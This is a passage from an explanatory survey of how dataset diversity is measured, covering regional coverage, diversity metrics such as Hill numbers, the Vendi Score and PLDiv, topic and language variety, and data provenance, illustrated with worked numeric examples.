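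The geographic claim had even less support. Mintun and colleagues put North America's share of the images in SA-1B at 7.7%, against 48.3% and 42.8% in the older datasets COCO and Open Images. Africa's share was 2.8% in SA-1B, 3.0% in COCO and 1.7% in Open Images. They took the locations for the older datasets from the photo site Flickr, which had locations for only 24% of COCO's training images and 18% of those in Open Images. The drop for North America is probably too large to be explained by the method, but the African shares are too close to rank. SA-1B has far more African images than the others, about 300,000, so whether Africa is better represented depends on whether it is measured by count or by share.

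None of this shows that the objects vary by region, which is a main reason for wanting photographs from many countries. Zhao and colleagues identify this as the missing validation and suggest comparing the kinds of objects found in different places, or displaying masks from each region side by side. Comparing kinds of objects would require new annotation, because SA-1B's masks have no labels. Outsiders also cannot repeat the country estimates, because Meta's agreement with the photo company prevents it from releasing the captions and Meta withheld the inferred locations.

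### Objections to the procedure

Collecting varied data costs money. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, including one from IKEA Assembly, a dataset of videos of people assembling furniture. Most of the people filmed were students from the team's computer science department, and only a quarter were women. The team lacked the resources to recruit more, and an off-the-shelf program for tracking body posture performed worse on the women.

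Zhao and colleagues concede that testing a dataset with several measures is hard when collection is expensive, and ask curators to at least explain their decisions. The IKEA case suggests this is a fair minimum, because the team could not afford a balanced group of participants but could still count who took part and warn users.

Documentation also takes time, and many widely used datasets already have gaps in theirs. Zhao and colleagues admit that research communities undervalue this work, and they propose changing the incentives through journals and conference tracks that treat datasets as contributions in their own right. Andrews also wants reviewers to judge how curators worked as well as what they produced. These changes would reward documentation but would not reduce the time it takes.

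A third objection is that careful curation conflicts with scale. Zhao and colleagues accept that it may slow a dataset's growth, but argue that models can benefit from smaller, carefully annotated collections. They cite the makers of TicketTalk, a dialogue dataset, for that view, but this is thin support for a general rule. Sampling is a more practical answer, at least for checking the data. To test the quality of SA-1B's masks, Mintun and colleagues had professional annotators correct those in 500 random images, about 50,000 masks. The original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90% in 94% of cases. Reading a few hundred captions by hand would similarly have given an error rate for the countries.

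Constructs change over time. The United States census, for example, has repeatedly revised its racial categories, which many datasets use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for such shifts, and they recommend accepting that every dataset reflects the period in which it was made and developing algorithms that can adapt to change. That may help the models, but a curator who claims racial diversity still needs to record which categories were used and when, so that later readers know what was counted.

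## How is diversity expressed as a number?

The simplest way to express diversity as a number is to count categories. Estève and colleagues found measurements of diversity in 188 language-processing papers, 78 of which used a count, for example of languages or distinct words. More informative measures also reflect how evenly instances are spread across the categories, or how much instances differ from one another.

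### Variety, balance and disparity

In 2007 Andy Stirling proposed describing diversity in any field by three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the elements fall among them, and disparity is how different the categories are. An electricity supply that draws on coal, nuclear and wind power has more disparity than one that draws on three kinds of coal, even if both split their output equally three ways. An increase in any component raises diversity if the other two stay the same. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, concludes that a proper measure should account for all three.

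Suppose the road-sign company has 100 photographs from four countries, split 70, 10, 10 and 10. The variety is four. Shannon entropy combines variety and balance:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

where each p is one category's share of the instances and ln is the natural logarithm. For the company's photographs, H is 0.94. An even split over the four countries would give 1.39, the highest value possible with four categories.

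Entropy is awkward to interpret because it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of categories. If photographs are spread evenly across countries, going from four countries to eight raises entropy only from 1.39 to 2.08. Raising e to the power H converts these values back to 4 and 8. For the company's photographs the result is 2.56, so they are as diverse as a set spread evenly over 2.56 countries. This is the effective number of countries, named after the effective number of species in ecology.

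The inverse Simpson index is another effective number:

1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … )

The squared shares of the four countries add up to 0.52. This is the chance that two photographs drawn at random come from the same country, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. The index is 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.92.

The same photographs therefore have 4, 2.56 or 1.92 countries. Each figure is correct, but they differ in how much weight they give to rare categories. A plain count treats a country with ten photographs the same as one with seventy, while the inverse Simpson index depends mostly on the country with the most photographs. All three are Hill numbers, a family of measures that ecologists increasingly favour, according to Estève and colleagues. Some ecologists recommend plotting the whole family as a curve rather than choosing one. A curator can achieve much the same by publishing each country's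 share of the photographs, which lets readers calculate any Hill number.

None of these numbers reflects disparity. A set of photographs from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden scores the same as one from Brazil, Japan, Kenya and Norway if the countries' shares match. A combined number also doesn't show which component produced it, since a set with a few evenly filled categories can score the same as one with many unevenly filled ones.

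*Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) therefore measures the three components separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, for balance. The coefficient is 0 for an even split over any number of countries, and 0.45 for the company's photographs. In language processing, Estève and colleagues found such pure measures of balance in only three of the 188 papers, and no measure that combined disparity with either of the other components.

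### Measures that need no categories

Many datasets have no natural categories. A curator can count the countries in a set of street photographs, but the number of kinds of street scene is less clear. Researchers can instead compare the instances directly. A model turns each instance into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar instances lie close together. A program then calculates the distance between every pair of embeddings. For text, researchers often use cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

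Mean pairwise distance is the average of these distances:

(sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

Fifty-two of the 188 papers used this average distance or the matching average similarity. It is easy to explain, but it can rank datasets in the wrong order. For example, four instances at 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a line are two pairs of exact copies. Four of the six distances between them are 1 and two are 0, so the mean is 0.67. Instances at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are all different and cover the line evenly, but their mean distance is lower, at 0.56.

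*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) gives a similar example in two dimensions. Sixteen points stacked four to a corner of a square have a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while sixteen points in an even grid have a mean of 0.71. Instances in the middle of the range lower the mean because they are fairly close to everything. A curator who selected photographs to maximise mean distance could therefore end up with only photographs taken at noon and midnight.

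The Vendi Score extends the effective number to data without categories. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical instances and 0 for completely dissimilar ones.
2. Put the similarity of every pair into a square table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each instance, and divide every entry by the number of instances.
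3. Find the eigenvalues of the matrix. These are numbers that summarise its structure, and here they are never negative and always add up to 1.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were category shares, and take the exponential of their entropy.

In the country example, if photographs from the same country were identical and photographs from different countries had nothing in common, the eigenvalues would be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, plus 96 zeros. The Vendi Score would be 2.56, the same as the effective number of countries. Real photographs are only partly alike, and the score reflects this. Two instances with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, which give an entropy of about 0.20 and a score of 1.22, so they count as only slightly more than one instance.

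The Vendi Score also ranks the four points on the line correctly. If similarity falls with distance along a bell curve a third of a unit wide, the score is 2.00 for the two pairs of copies and 2.94 for the evenly spread points.

Friedman and Dieng found the same problem among programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi Score. Its molecules were mostly unlike one another, but they included clusters of identical or nearly identical ones. In another test, five captions that different people wrote for the same picture had an average Vendi Score of 4.88, so they were almost entirely different. A standard method of generating five captions by computer produced the equivalent of about three completely different captions.

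In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) extend the Vendi Score to a family of scores that, like the Hill numbers, differ in how much weight they give to rare items. They recommend a version that is sensitive to rare items for measuring diversity, and one at the opposite extreme for detecting duplicates.

Data can have a high Vendi Score without being useful. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly because no two samples are alike, so they advise reporting a measure of quality as well.

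### Three axioms and their cost

Examples can expose a bad measure but can't show that a measure is sound. Mironov and Prokhorenkova therefore set out three axioms, or properties that any reliable measure should have, for datasets with a fixed number of instances:

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances between instances increase and none decrease, diversity must rise.
- **Uniqueness:** if a copy of one instance replaces an instance that had no copies, diversity must fall.
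- **Continuity:** very small changes in the distances must not make the score jump.

They checked 14 existing measures, and none had all three properties. The table shows some of the 14, followed by two measures they constructed.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes | No | Yes | Grows with the square of the number of instances |
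| Largest pairwise distance | No | No | Yes | Square |
| Smallest pairwise distance | No | No | Yes | Square |
| Share of instances that are distinct | No | Yes | No | Proportional to the number |
| Vendi Score | No | No | Yes | Cube, or less with short embeddings |
| Rényi kernel entropy, from the average squared similarity | Yes | No | Yes | Square |
| MultiDimVolume | Yes | Yes | Yes | No fast method known |
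| IntegralMaxClique | Yes | Yes | Yes | No fast method known |

The Vendi Score's failures are less obvious than those of mean distance. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three points, where one stays at distance 1 from each of the other two. When the distance between those two grows from 1.76 to 1.99, the score should rise, but it drops from about 2.294 to 2.288. The score can also violate uniqueness. If four points lie at 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, moving the last one to 0.25 increases the number of distinct points from two to three but lowers the score. *PLDiv* (2026), which compares measures on an older set of axioms from ecology, also reports that the Vendi Score does not always satisfy monotonicity.

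MultiDimVolume satisfies all three axioms, but it takes a lot of computation because it has to compare groups of every size. It multiplies together all the distances between instances in a group, so a group that contains duplicates scores 0. It finds the largest product among groups of two, then among groups of three, and so on, and adds these up. For the points 0, 0, 1 and 1, the best pair scores 1 and every larger group scores 0, for a total of 1. The evenly spread points score 1 for the best pair, 0.22 for the best three and 0.02 for all four, for a total of about 1.24.

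With four points there are 11 groups to check, and each extra point roughly doubles the number. IntegralMaxClique has the same difficulty because it requires finding the largest group whose members are all at least a given distance apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova proved that both measures are NP-hard to compute, so a fast method for either would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method. They suggest that the measures might still be usable on around 100 items, such as a list of recommendations, but most datasets are far larger.

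Ban and colleagues found a measure that takes less computation, for instances that are points in ordinary geometric space, such as embeddings. Geometric Kernel Diversity puts a mound with a volume of 1 over each point and measures the total volume the mounds cover, counting any overlap once. Duplicates of a point therefore add nothing, while points far apart add almost 1 each. The measure satisfies all three axioms, and a computer can calculate it exactly and quickly in up to three dimensions.

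Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, and for these Ban and colleagues offer a fast estimate based on random sampling. The estimate can vary from run to run, so the axioms hold only for the exact value. It is still unknown whether a fast measure exists for distances of any kind, including those that do not correspond to points in space.

The user also has to choose the width of the mounds. With a width of 0.1, the two pairs of copies score 1.98 and the evenly spread points 3.57. With a width of 1, the mounds overlap so much that the scores are 1.45 and 1.49. The evenly spread points correctly score higher both times, but the second pair of scores alone would suggest that the two sets are almost equally diverse.

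The axioms suit a curator who regards copies as waste, but not one who wants to know whether a single image dominates the set. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure satisfies both uniqueness and continuity, its score cannot depend on which instances have copies. Suppose a set of 100 pictures contains only four different images. A measure that satisfies both axioms must give the same score whether each image appears 25 times or one appears 97 times and the other three once each. If the four images were completely dissimilar, the Vendi Score would be 4 in the first case and 1.18 in the second. Stirling would call this a difference in balance, and any continuous measure that reflects it must violate uniqueness.

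### Testing the measures on known data

Diversity measures are numerous, and their names are confusing. Estève and colleagues counted about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Roughly half fit none of Stirling's components, including measures that compare a dataset with a reference set and word-level ones such as the share of distinct words in a text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) report that one paper uses the name "Remote-Clique" for the sum of pairwise distances and another uses it for their mean.

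Su and colleagues built a benchmark called EmbDivBench to find out which of Stirling's components such measures respond to. They tested 21 measures based on embeddings, which they sort into four families:

- **Distance-based** measures summarise the pairwise distances directly. Besides the mean, they include Chamfer distance, the average distance from each instance to its nearest neighbour.
- **Geometry-based** measures describe the space that the instances occupy, such as the volume of the smallest convex shape around them.
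- **Distribution-based** measures, such as the Vendi Score, describe how the instances are distributed, often by using entropy.
- **Graph-based** measures treat the instances as a network. One is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every instance.

Graph entropy is another graph-based measure. For each instance, it divides the distance to every other instance by the total of those distances, then calculates the entropy of the resulting shares. The score is the sum of these entropies, and it is highest when each instance is equally far from all the others.

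For each component, Su and colleagues made a series of five datasets in which only that component increased. Every dataset had 10,000 instances. Some series were simulated, with clusters of random points representing categories. Others consisted of sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as categories and broader domains as groups of related topics. The table describes the Wikipedia series and the measures Su and colleagues recommend.

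| Component | What changed over the five datasets | What stayed fixed | Recommended measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | From 10 topics to 50 | Even spread, 10 domains | Chamfer distance or minimum spanning tree |
| Balance | From one topic with half the sentences to an even spread | 50 topics, 10 domains | Graph entropy |
| Disparity | From 10 domains to 50 | 50 topics, even spread | Minimum spanning tree |

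Each measure's score is the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the true ordering. A perfect ordering scores 1, swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers that to 0.9, and a complete reversal scores −1. The results are averages over five versions of each series, made with different random choices.

On the simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between versions. No measure did so on the Wikipedia sentences. Graph entropy came closest, averaging 0.88 over the three components. The best measures in the other families were cluster inertia (0.85), Chamfer distance (0.82) and the Vendi Score (0.77). Cluster inertia is based on how far instances lie from the centre of their cluster.

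Disparity was the hardest component to measure on both simulated and Wikipedia data. One measure, the log-determinant, scored a perfect 1.00 on simulated disparity but only 0.24 on Wikipedia. The test may be partly responsible, because Su and colleagues increased disparity by drawing topics from more domains, and topics from different domains can be close in meaning, as "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are. A manual check also found that 134 of 750 sentences did not match their topic labels, though this error was about as common at low levels of diversity as at high ones.

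Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. The evidence for this is mixed. It was one of the six measures that did well on the simulated data, although several others did better. Its average roughly halved on the Wikipedia sentences, but those results came from a single embedding model, and with other models it did better on some components. Its failure on the four points on the line is a stronger argument against it, because that failure doesn't depend on an embedding.

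Graph entropy also has a serious flaw, which is that it ignores scale because it divides by the total distance. Three photographs that are all 0.1 apart get the same score as three that are all 0.9 apart, which violates monotonicity. The minimum spanning tree gives the two sets of points on the line the same score, since the links add up to 1 in both. Su and colleagues did not test the axioms, which they regard as complementary to their benchmark. A measure can do well on one and badly on the other, so a curator should check both.

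They also tested only whether measures rank equally sized datasets correctly. Graph entropy and the length of the minimum spanning tree are sums that grow with the number of instances, so comparing a dataset of 10,000 instances with one of 50,000 would require drawing samples of equal size first. The size of a difference in scores is also hard to interpret, because nobody has shown how large it must be for people to notice it or for a model to benefit.

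No measure responded to only one of the three components. A rise in graph entropy, for example, could come from more topics, a more even spread or both. A curator who needs to know which component changed should therefore also report the category shares, if the dataset has categories.

Several diversity measures are quick to compute. On a Wikipedia dataset, mean pairwise distance took about 10 seconds and graph entropy only slightly longer. The Vendi Score took about 3% as long as mean pairwise distance, because the embeddings had few dimensions compared with the number of sentences. Another measure, MagArea, took more than 100 times as long as mean pairwise distance.

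### How the embedding decides what is measured

All these measures depend on the embedding, which determines which instances count as similar. Friedman and Dieng showed this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. When they compared the pictures by their raw pixels, aquarium fish were among the most diverse categories because the pictures varied in colour, brightness and orientation. Cockroaches were among the least diverse because many of the pictures had the same white background.

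Friedman and Dieng then used embeddings from Inception, a model trained to recognise objects, and the ranking changed. Castles now had low diversity, while clocks and keyboards had high diversity, and they could only guess why. In a collection of cat photographs, the embeddings differed mainly by breed, while the pixels differed mainly in lightness and colour. A curator could therefore report the same photographs as varied or uniform, depending on the embedding.

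Text embeddings differ in the same way. When Su and colleagues switched to a model trained to recognise writing style, the measures no longer tracked topic variety. This is expected because a hundred encyclopedia articles on different subjects can all be written in one style.

How well a diversity measure performs can depend on the model used, even among models meant to capture the same property. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, the main model, but reasonable on both with Qwen3. With E5, it was strong on balance but weak on variety. Graph entropy scored 0.80 on disparity with MiniLM but only 0.50 with Qwen3. Su and colleagues recommend the minimum spanning tree for disparity because it averaged 0.70 across the three models, against 0.61 for graph entropy.

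An embedding model can also have gaps in its own training. In the study by Pouget and colleagues, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower for the CN Tower. It would probably place photographs of the two close together, so adding Iranian pictures to a Canadian collection would raise the diversity score less than it should. The embedding may therefore capture variety worst in the places that a dataset most needs to add.

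In measurement theory terms, the embedding is part of how a curator operationalises diversity, and its validity should be checked like any other indicator's. Su and colleagues advise confirming that an embedding responds to the property of interest before relying on it. The road-sign company could test this with two small sets of photographs, one showing the same sign in many kinds of weather and the other showing many different signs on a sunny day. If the company wants to measure variety in signs, the second set should score clearly higher. If the first set scores higher, the embedding is mostly measuring variety in weather.

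## How is variety of content and topic assessed?

An auditor assesses variety in content or topic by choosing a property that every instance has, sorting the instances by it and looking at how they are distributed. For pictures the property might be the weather, and for text it might be vocabulary, language or subject. The same methods apply to composition, which is what an instance contains, and domain, which is what it is about, but the curator often decides how to separate the two. A photograph of a surgical operation, for example, contains a mask, a lamp and a patient, and is also about medicine. At least seven of the 18 datasets that Zhao and colleagues list under domain diversity also appear in their list for composition.

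### What pictures contain

Counting object classes is a simple way to describe a set of images, but the count depends on the rule for including a class. iNat2021, a dataset of plants, animals and fungi, includes only species that "enough" people had observed "enough" times in one year. Its creators acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary, and a lower one would have given more classes.

Viewpoint is hard to count, so curators often record a property of the camera instead. For VRAI, a set of vehicle photographs taken from drones, the curators reported flying heights of 15 to 80 metres. Height is easy to record but doesn't fully describe viewpoint, because two pictures taken from 40 metres can show opposite sides of the same car.

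The choice of categories can greatly change a claim about variety. *MOTSynth* (2021) lists nine kinds of weather for its pedestrian videos, which were made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Sindagi, Yasarla and Patel (2019), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Crowd Counting*, list three for JHU-Crowd, a set of photographs they gathered from the web. The table compares these categories with those of GTA5 Crowd Counting, which was made with the same game as MOTSynth.

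| JHU-Crowd | MOTSynth | GTA5 Crowd Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rainy, thunder | Rain, thunder |
| Snow | Blizzard | None |
| Fog or haze | Foggy, smog | Foggy |
| No category | Clear, extra sunny, cloudy, overcast | Clear, extra sunny, clouds, overcast |

MOTSynth has nine weather categories and JHU-Crowd has three, mostly because they label weather differently. MOTSynth divides dry weather into four categories, while JHU-Crowd has categories only for weather that makes a picture harder to read. GTA5 Crowd Counting has more than twice as many categories as JHU-Crowd but none for snow. A developer who needs a model to work in winter would learn more from the category names than from the number of categories.

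The number of categories also doesn't show how many images each one has. JHU-Crowd has 151 images with rain, 190 with snow and 175 with fog or haze, or 516 out of 4,250. If the other 88% all show fair weather, the inverse Simpson index gives an effective number of only 1.29 kinds of weather. MOTSynth uses randomly chosen weather for its recordings, which should give a more even spread.

Recording the same scene in different lighting increases the number of videos but not the number of settings. MOTSynth has 768 video sequences but only 384 scenes, because its makers recorded each scene once by day and once by night. The videos contain about 1.4 million frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. A claim about variety could cite any of these numbers, but only the number of scenes measures how many different settings the dataset contains.

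### Variety by instruction

Most photographs on the web show things as people usually like to photograph them, so a chair tends to stand upright in a tidy room. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, built a test set that avoids this by telling people how to take each picture. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to photograph objects at home. For each picture, a program chose at random:

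- one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom);
- one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees);
- one of 50 ways to turn the object.

An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to hold or place the object. Barbu and colleagues did not show example photographs, because workers might then have looked for similar objects. They also offered workers the rarer objects more often, which kept the classes fairly even.

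Barbu and colleagues discarded about 48% of the 95,824 pictures the workers took. In 23% of the pictures, workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Another 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have used the same backgrounds. Without the manual check, the instructions would have been poor evidence of variety.

The finished ObjectNet set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, or about 160 per class. Four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, so an average class can include at most about 27% of them. The actual rotations were also less evenly distributed than the requested ones, partly because some objects are hard to balance on a corner. The collection method also excluded beds, plants and fire alarms, which workers could not safely or easily move, and limited the images to indoor scenes.

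Barbu and colleagues tested six models trained on ImageNet and released between 2012 and 2018. They report a 40–45% drop in performance from ImageNet to ObjectNet on the 113 classes the two datasets share. When they examined rotation, background and viewpoint separately, each lowered the scores.

Models have since improved greatly. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its largest model reached 88.2% accuracy on the 113 shared classes, which researchers usually test, and 79.0% on all 313. The usual version of the test therefore has all the varied angles and rooms but only about a third of the object classes, and it favours models that do well on ImageNet's classes. The choice of classes also affects comparisons between models. The same model led an older one, InternVL-C, by 7.6 percentage points on the shared classes and 11.8 on the full set.

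### Counting words

For text, the oldest and simplest measures count words. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n applies the same idea to a collection and to sequences of n consecutive words:

(number of different n-word sequences) ÷ (total number of n-word sequences)

Distinct-1 is therefore the type-token ratio of the whole collection. Suppose the road-sign company compares two pairs of captions.

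| Captions | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "A lorry blocks the road" and "One truck obstructs this street" | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.00 |
| "The car passed the bus" and "The bus passed the car" | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 |

The first pair gets the highest possible scores although both captions describe the same scene. The second pair describes two different events and scores much lower. Both measures depend on wording rather than meaning.

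Self-BLEU measures overlap between the texts in a collection. It is based on BLEU, a score designed to compare a machine translation with human ones. BLEU combines the shares of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference texts. To calculate Self-BLEU, a program scores each text in the collection with all the others as references and averages the results. A high Self-BLEU means low diversity, so researchers often subtract it from 1.

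BLEU multiplies the four shares together before taking a root, so one zero makes the whole score zero. The captions in each pair have no three consecutive words in common, so plain Self-BLEU gives both pairs 0, the score for maximum diversity. Many programs add a small correction to avoid these zeros. Two researchers can therefore get different scores for the same short texts, and readers can't tell why unless both report which version they used.

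Text length also affects these measures. "A lorry blocks the road" has five different words out of five, a ratio of 1.00. "A lorry blocks the road and the driver waits beside the lorry" has nine out of twelve, or 0.75. The longer caption gives more information but scores lower, because longer texts have to repeat common words such as "the". A collection of a million words that draws on a vocabulary of 10,000 cannot score above 0.01, however varied its subjects. A fair comparison needs samples with the same number of words.

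Word counts are useful for finding repeated phrases, such as a cookie notice copied into thousands of web pages. A curator also needs a measure of meaning, such as one based on embeddings, to support a claim that the ideas in a dataset vary.

### Counting languages

To count languages, a curator uses labels from the source or runs a program that identifies the language of each text. The result depends on the minimum amount of text required to count a language. A collection of 990 English captions, nine Welsh ones and one Breton one covers three languages, but its effective number of languages is 1.02.

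Even a balanced list can consist of languages with very similar structures. Linguists compare languages by typological features, such as the usual order of subject, verb and object. The table compares two sets of three languages on three such features.

| Language | Usual order | Words like "in" come | Pitch changes a word's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Subject, verb, object | Before the noun | No |
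| Portuguese | Subject, verb, object | Before the noun | No |
| Italian | Subject, verb, object | Before the noun | No |
| Turkish | Subject, object, verb | After the noun | No |
| Yoruba | Subject, verb, object | Before the noun | Yes |
| Welsh | Verb, subject, object | Before the noun | No |

A set of Spanish, Portuguese and Italian and a set of Turkish, Yoruba and Welsh would each count as three languages. The languages in the first set do not differ on any of the three features. In the second set, Turkish and Yoruba differ on all three, and Welsh differs from each of them on two, so an average pair differs on 78% of the features.

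The features have to suit the purpose. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so the second set would be no better than the first for testing whether a model can read unfamiliar scripts on road signs. Nguyen and Ploeger note that researchers now have standard metrics for the spread of languages in a dataset but have paid less attention to variety within a single language.

Curators do not always use such metrics. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* reviewed claims about structurally diverse languages and found no agreed criteria for making them. The actual spread of languages varied considerably from paper to paper. The review also showed that a skewed choice of languages can make a multilingual model look better than it is.

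Translation can add languages to a dataset without changing its topics. X-CSQA, for example, extends English question-answering tests to other languages, but a question about baseball is still about baseball when translated into Swahili.

### Sorting by topic

Curators assign topics in three main ways. The one that takes the least work is to label every instance by its source. In TVR, a dataset of television clips, each clip has the genre of its show, so a hospital scene in a comedy counts as comedy. These labels are adequate when each source covers one subject, but not for a source like a newspaper's website, which has recipes, match reports and court cases.

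A curator can also start from a fixed list of subjects and gather material for each. The scientific papers in S2-VLUE come from 19 disciplines. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in 2020, has questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. A fixed list makes missing subjects easy to spot, but it does not guarantee balance. Professional law alone accounts for about one in nine of MMLU's test questions.

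Web text arrives unsorted, so curators can train a classifier to assign topics. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which classifies pages by 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as news article and tutorial. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained smaller, faster classifiers on those labels to sort the rest. Separating topic from format helps with the confusion over genre, because a tutorial on tax and a news article on tax share a topic but not a format.

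A classifier's mistakes can distort the counts for small categories most. Suppose 9,900 web pages are about health and 100 are about law. If the classifier finds all the law pages but mislabels 2% of the health pages as law, it will label 298 pages as law, about two-thirds of them incorrectly. An overall accuracy of 98% would not reveal this problem, so an auditor should check some pages from every category by hand.

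Variety, balance and disparity apply to topics as they do to countries. Nguyen and Ploeger point out that adding more data can't reduce the number of topics but can make the balance worse. People may disagree about whether the range is wide enough. The makers of a 2018 language benchmark said it covered "a diverse range of text genres", but later critics called it "hardly diverse".

A dataset can cover many subjects and still have a narrow cultural range. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people examine 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Of these questions, 28% required culturally sensitive knowledge, such as familiarity with a region's laws or customs. Much of MMLU, including its algebra, has little to do with any region, but 84.9% of the questions that required geographic knowledge concerned North America or Europe.

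This concentration affects results as well as coverage. Singh and colleagues released the test in 42 languages with the culturally sensitive questions marked, and models ranked differently on those questions than on the whole test. A developer who reported only "57 subjects in 42 languages" would be giving accurate counts that don't reveal the concentration.

### More text without new content

A dataset can grow without gaining variety. In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, Wu (2026) distinguishes redundancy, where content repeats, from a lack of diversity, where content doesn't repeat but has little meaningful variation. Wu cites findings that 3–14% of the text in collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, appears in nearly identical form in several documents. Software can remove these copies, but removing them doesn't add missing topics or styles.

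Synthetic text makes redundancy harder to detect. If the road-sign company has a language model rewrite each of its 1,000 captions nine times, it will have 10,000 captions with different wording and no new scenes. *PLDiv* proposes a measure for detecting this kind of collapse. In its basic form, the measure takes the links of the embeddings' minimum spanning tree and calculates

(d₁² + d₂² + … ) ÷ 4

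where each d is the length of one link. An exact copy adds a link of length 0 and leaves the score unchanged. A close paraphrase should add very little.

The first redundancy test used Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions for training language models. The researchers drew 400 instructions and replaced up to 75% of them with others from the same category that closely resembled the ones they kept, leaving the size of the set unchanged.

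| Share replaced | Average PLDiv score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 115.5 |
| 10% | 112.2 |
| 25% | 107.9 |
| 50% | 99.7 |
| 75% | 92.7 |

PLDiv tracked the share of original instructions more closely than the other measures tested, including the Vendi Score, Distinct-1, Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU. However, its score fell by only about 20% when three-quarters of the set had been replaced, so a curator could not recognise the redundancy from a single score of 92.7. The replacements were also fairly loose copies. Their average cosine similarity to the instructions they resembled was about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for random pairs from the same category. People had written both the replacements and the instructions they resembled.

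The second test did use synthetic text. It started with 90 mathematics problems, nearly all from olympiads, each with two different solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers replaced steps in the second solution with GPT-5.6's paraphrases of steps from the first, until both solutions followed the same reasoning in different words. Distinct-1 rose by 0.5%, so by that measure the text became slightly more diverse. The basic PLDiv score fell by 9.0% and the Vendi Score by 4.2%, but the Vendi Score better predicted how many steps had been replaced.

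A second version of PLDiv, which measures loops instead of links, did much better. It fell by 59.5% and was the best predictor of the share of steps replaced. Two solutions to one problem form a loop because they start from the same question, take separate routes and meet at the same answer. The loop closes as the routes become more alike. But the researchers built this shape into the data by connecting both solutions to a shared question and answer. Ordinary collections of documents don't have this structure, so the result may not apply to them.

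PLDiv matched human judgements of diversity less well in sets of ten story endings. In 118 of 203 sets, at least one ending appeared more than once. People noticed these repeats, but the repeats had little effect on PLDiv scores. On the 85 sets without repeats, PLDiv matched human ratings better than the other metrics did with all five embedding models, though sometimes only slightly (with one model, its correlation was 0.549, against 0.541 for the Vendi Score).

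Because the formula squares the links, it also gives a higher score to a few large gaps than to many small ones, a flaw that these tests did not reveal. Four points at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have links of 0, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.25. Four evenly spread points at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have three links of 1/3, for a score of 0.08. PLDiv therefore wrongly ranks two pairs of exact copies above four different instances, as mean pairwise distance does. Its score also grows with the size of the dataset, from 46.5 for 5,000 images to 232.9 for 40,000 in one test. A company checking whether its 9,000 paraphrased captions had added variety would need to compare samples of equal size from before and after, and read some of the new captions next to the old.

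## How is variety of sources and places assessed?

Source diversity covers both the outlet that supplied an instance (a website, platform or earlier dataset) and the place where someone photographed, recorded or wrote it. An auditor has to measure these separately, because a dataset can vary widely in one but not the other. For example, a thousand pictures from the photo site Flickr can come from 90 countries.

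### Counting outlets

The simplest way to count web outlets is by domain, the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as bbc.co.uk. The auditor extracts the domain from each instance's address and calculates each domain's share of the dataset.

Counting web domains can overstate variety, for example when 50 newspaper sites reprint the same agency report. It can also understate variety, because YouTube counts as one domain however many people upload videos to it. A web address shows only where the curator found an instance, which may not be where it first appeared.

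Provenance tracing deals with that last problem. The auditor uses the papers, websites and code repositories that describe a dataset to trace it back to the original material. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, did this by hand for 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. They belong to the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group whose earlier audit covered 1,858 text datasets. The table gives their main results. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

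| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Major source | Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia: over 1 trillion of 2.1 trillion tokens | YouTube: 69% | YouTube: 71% |
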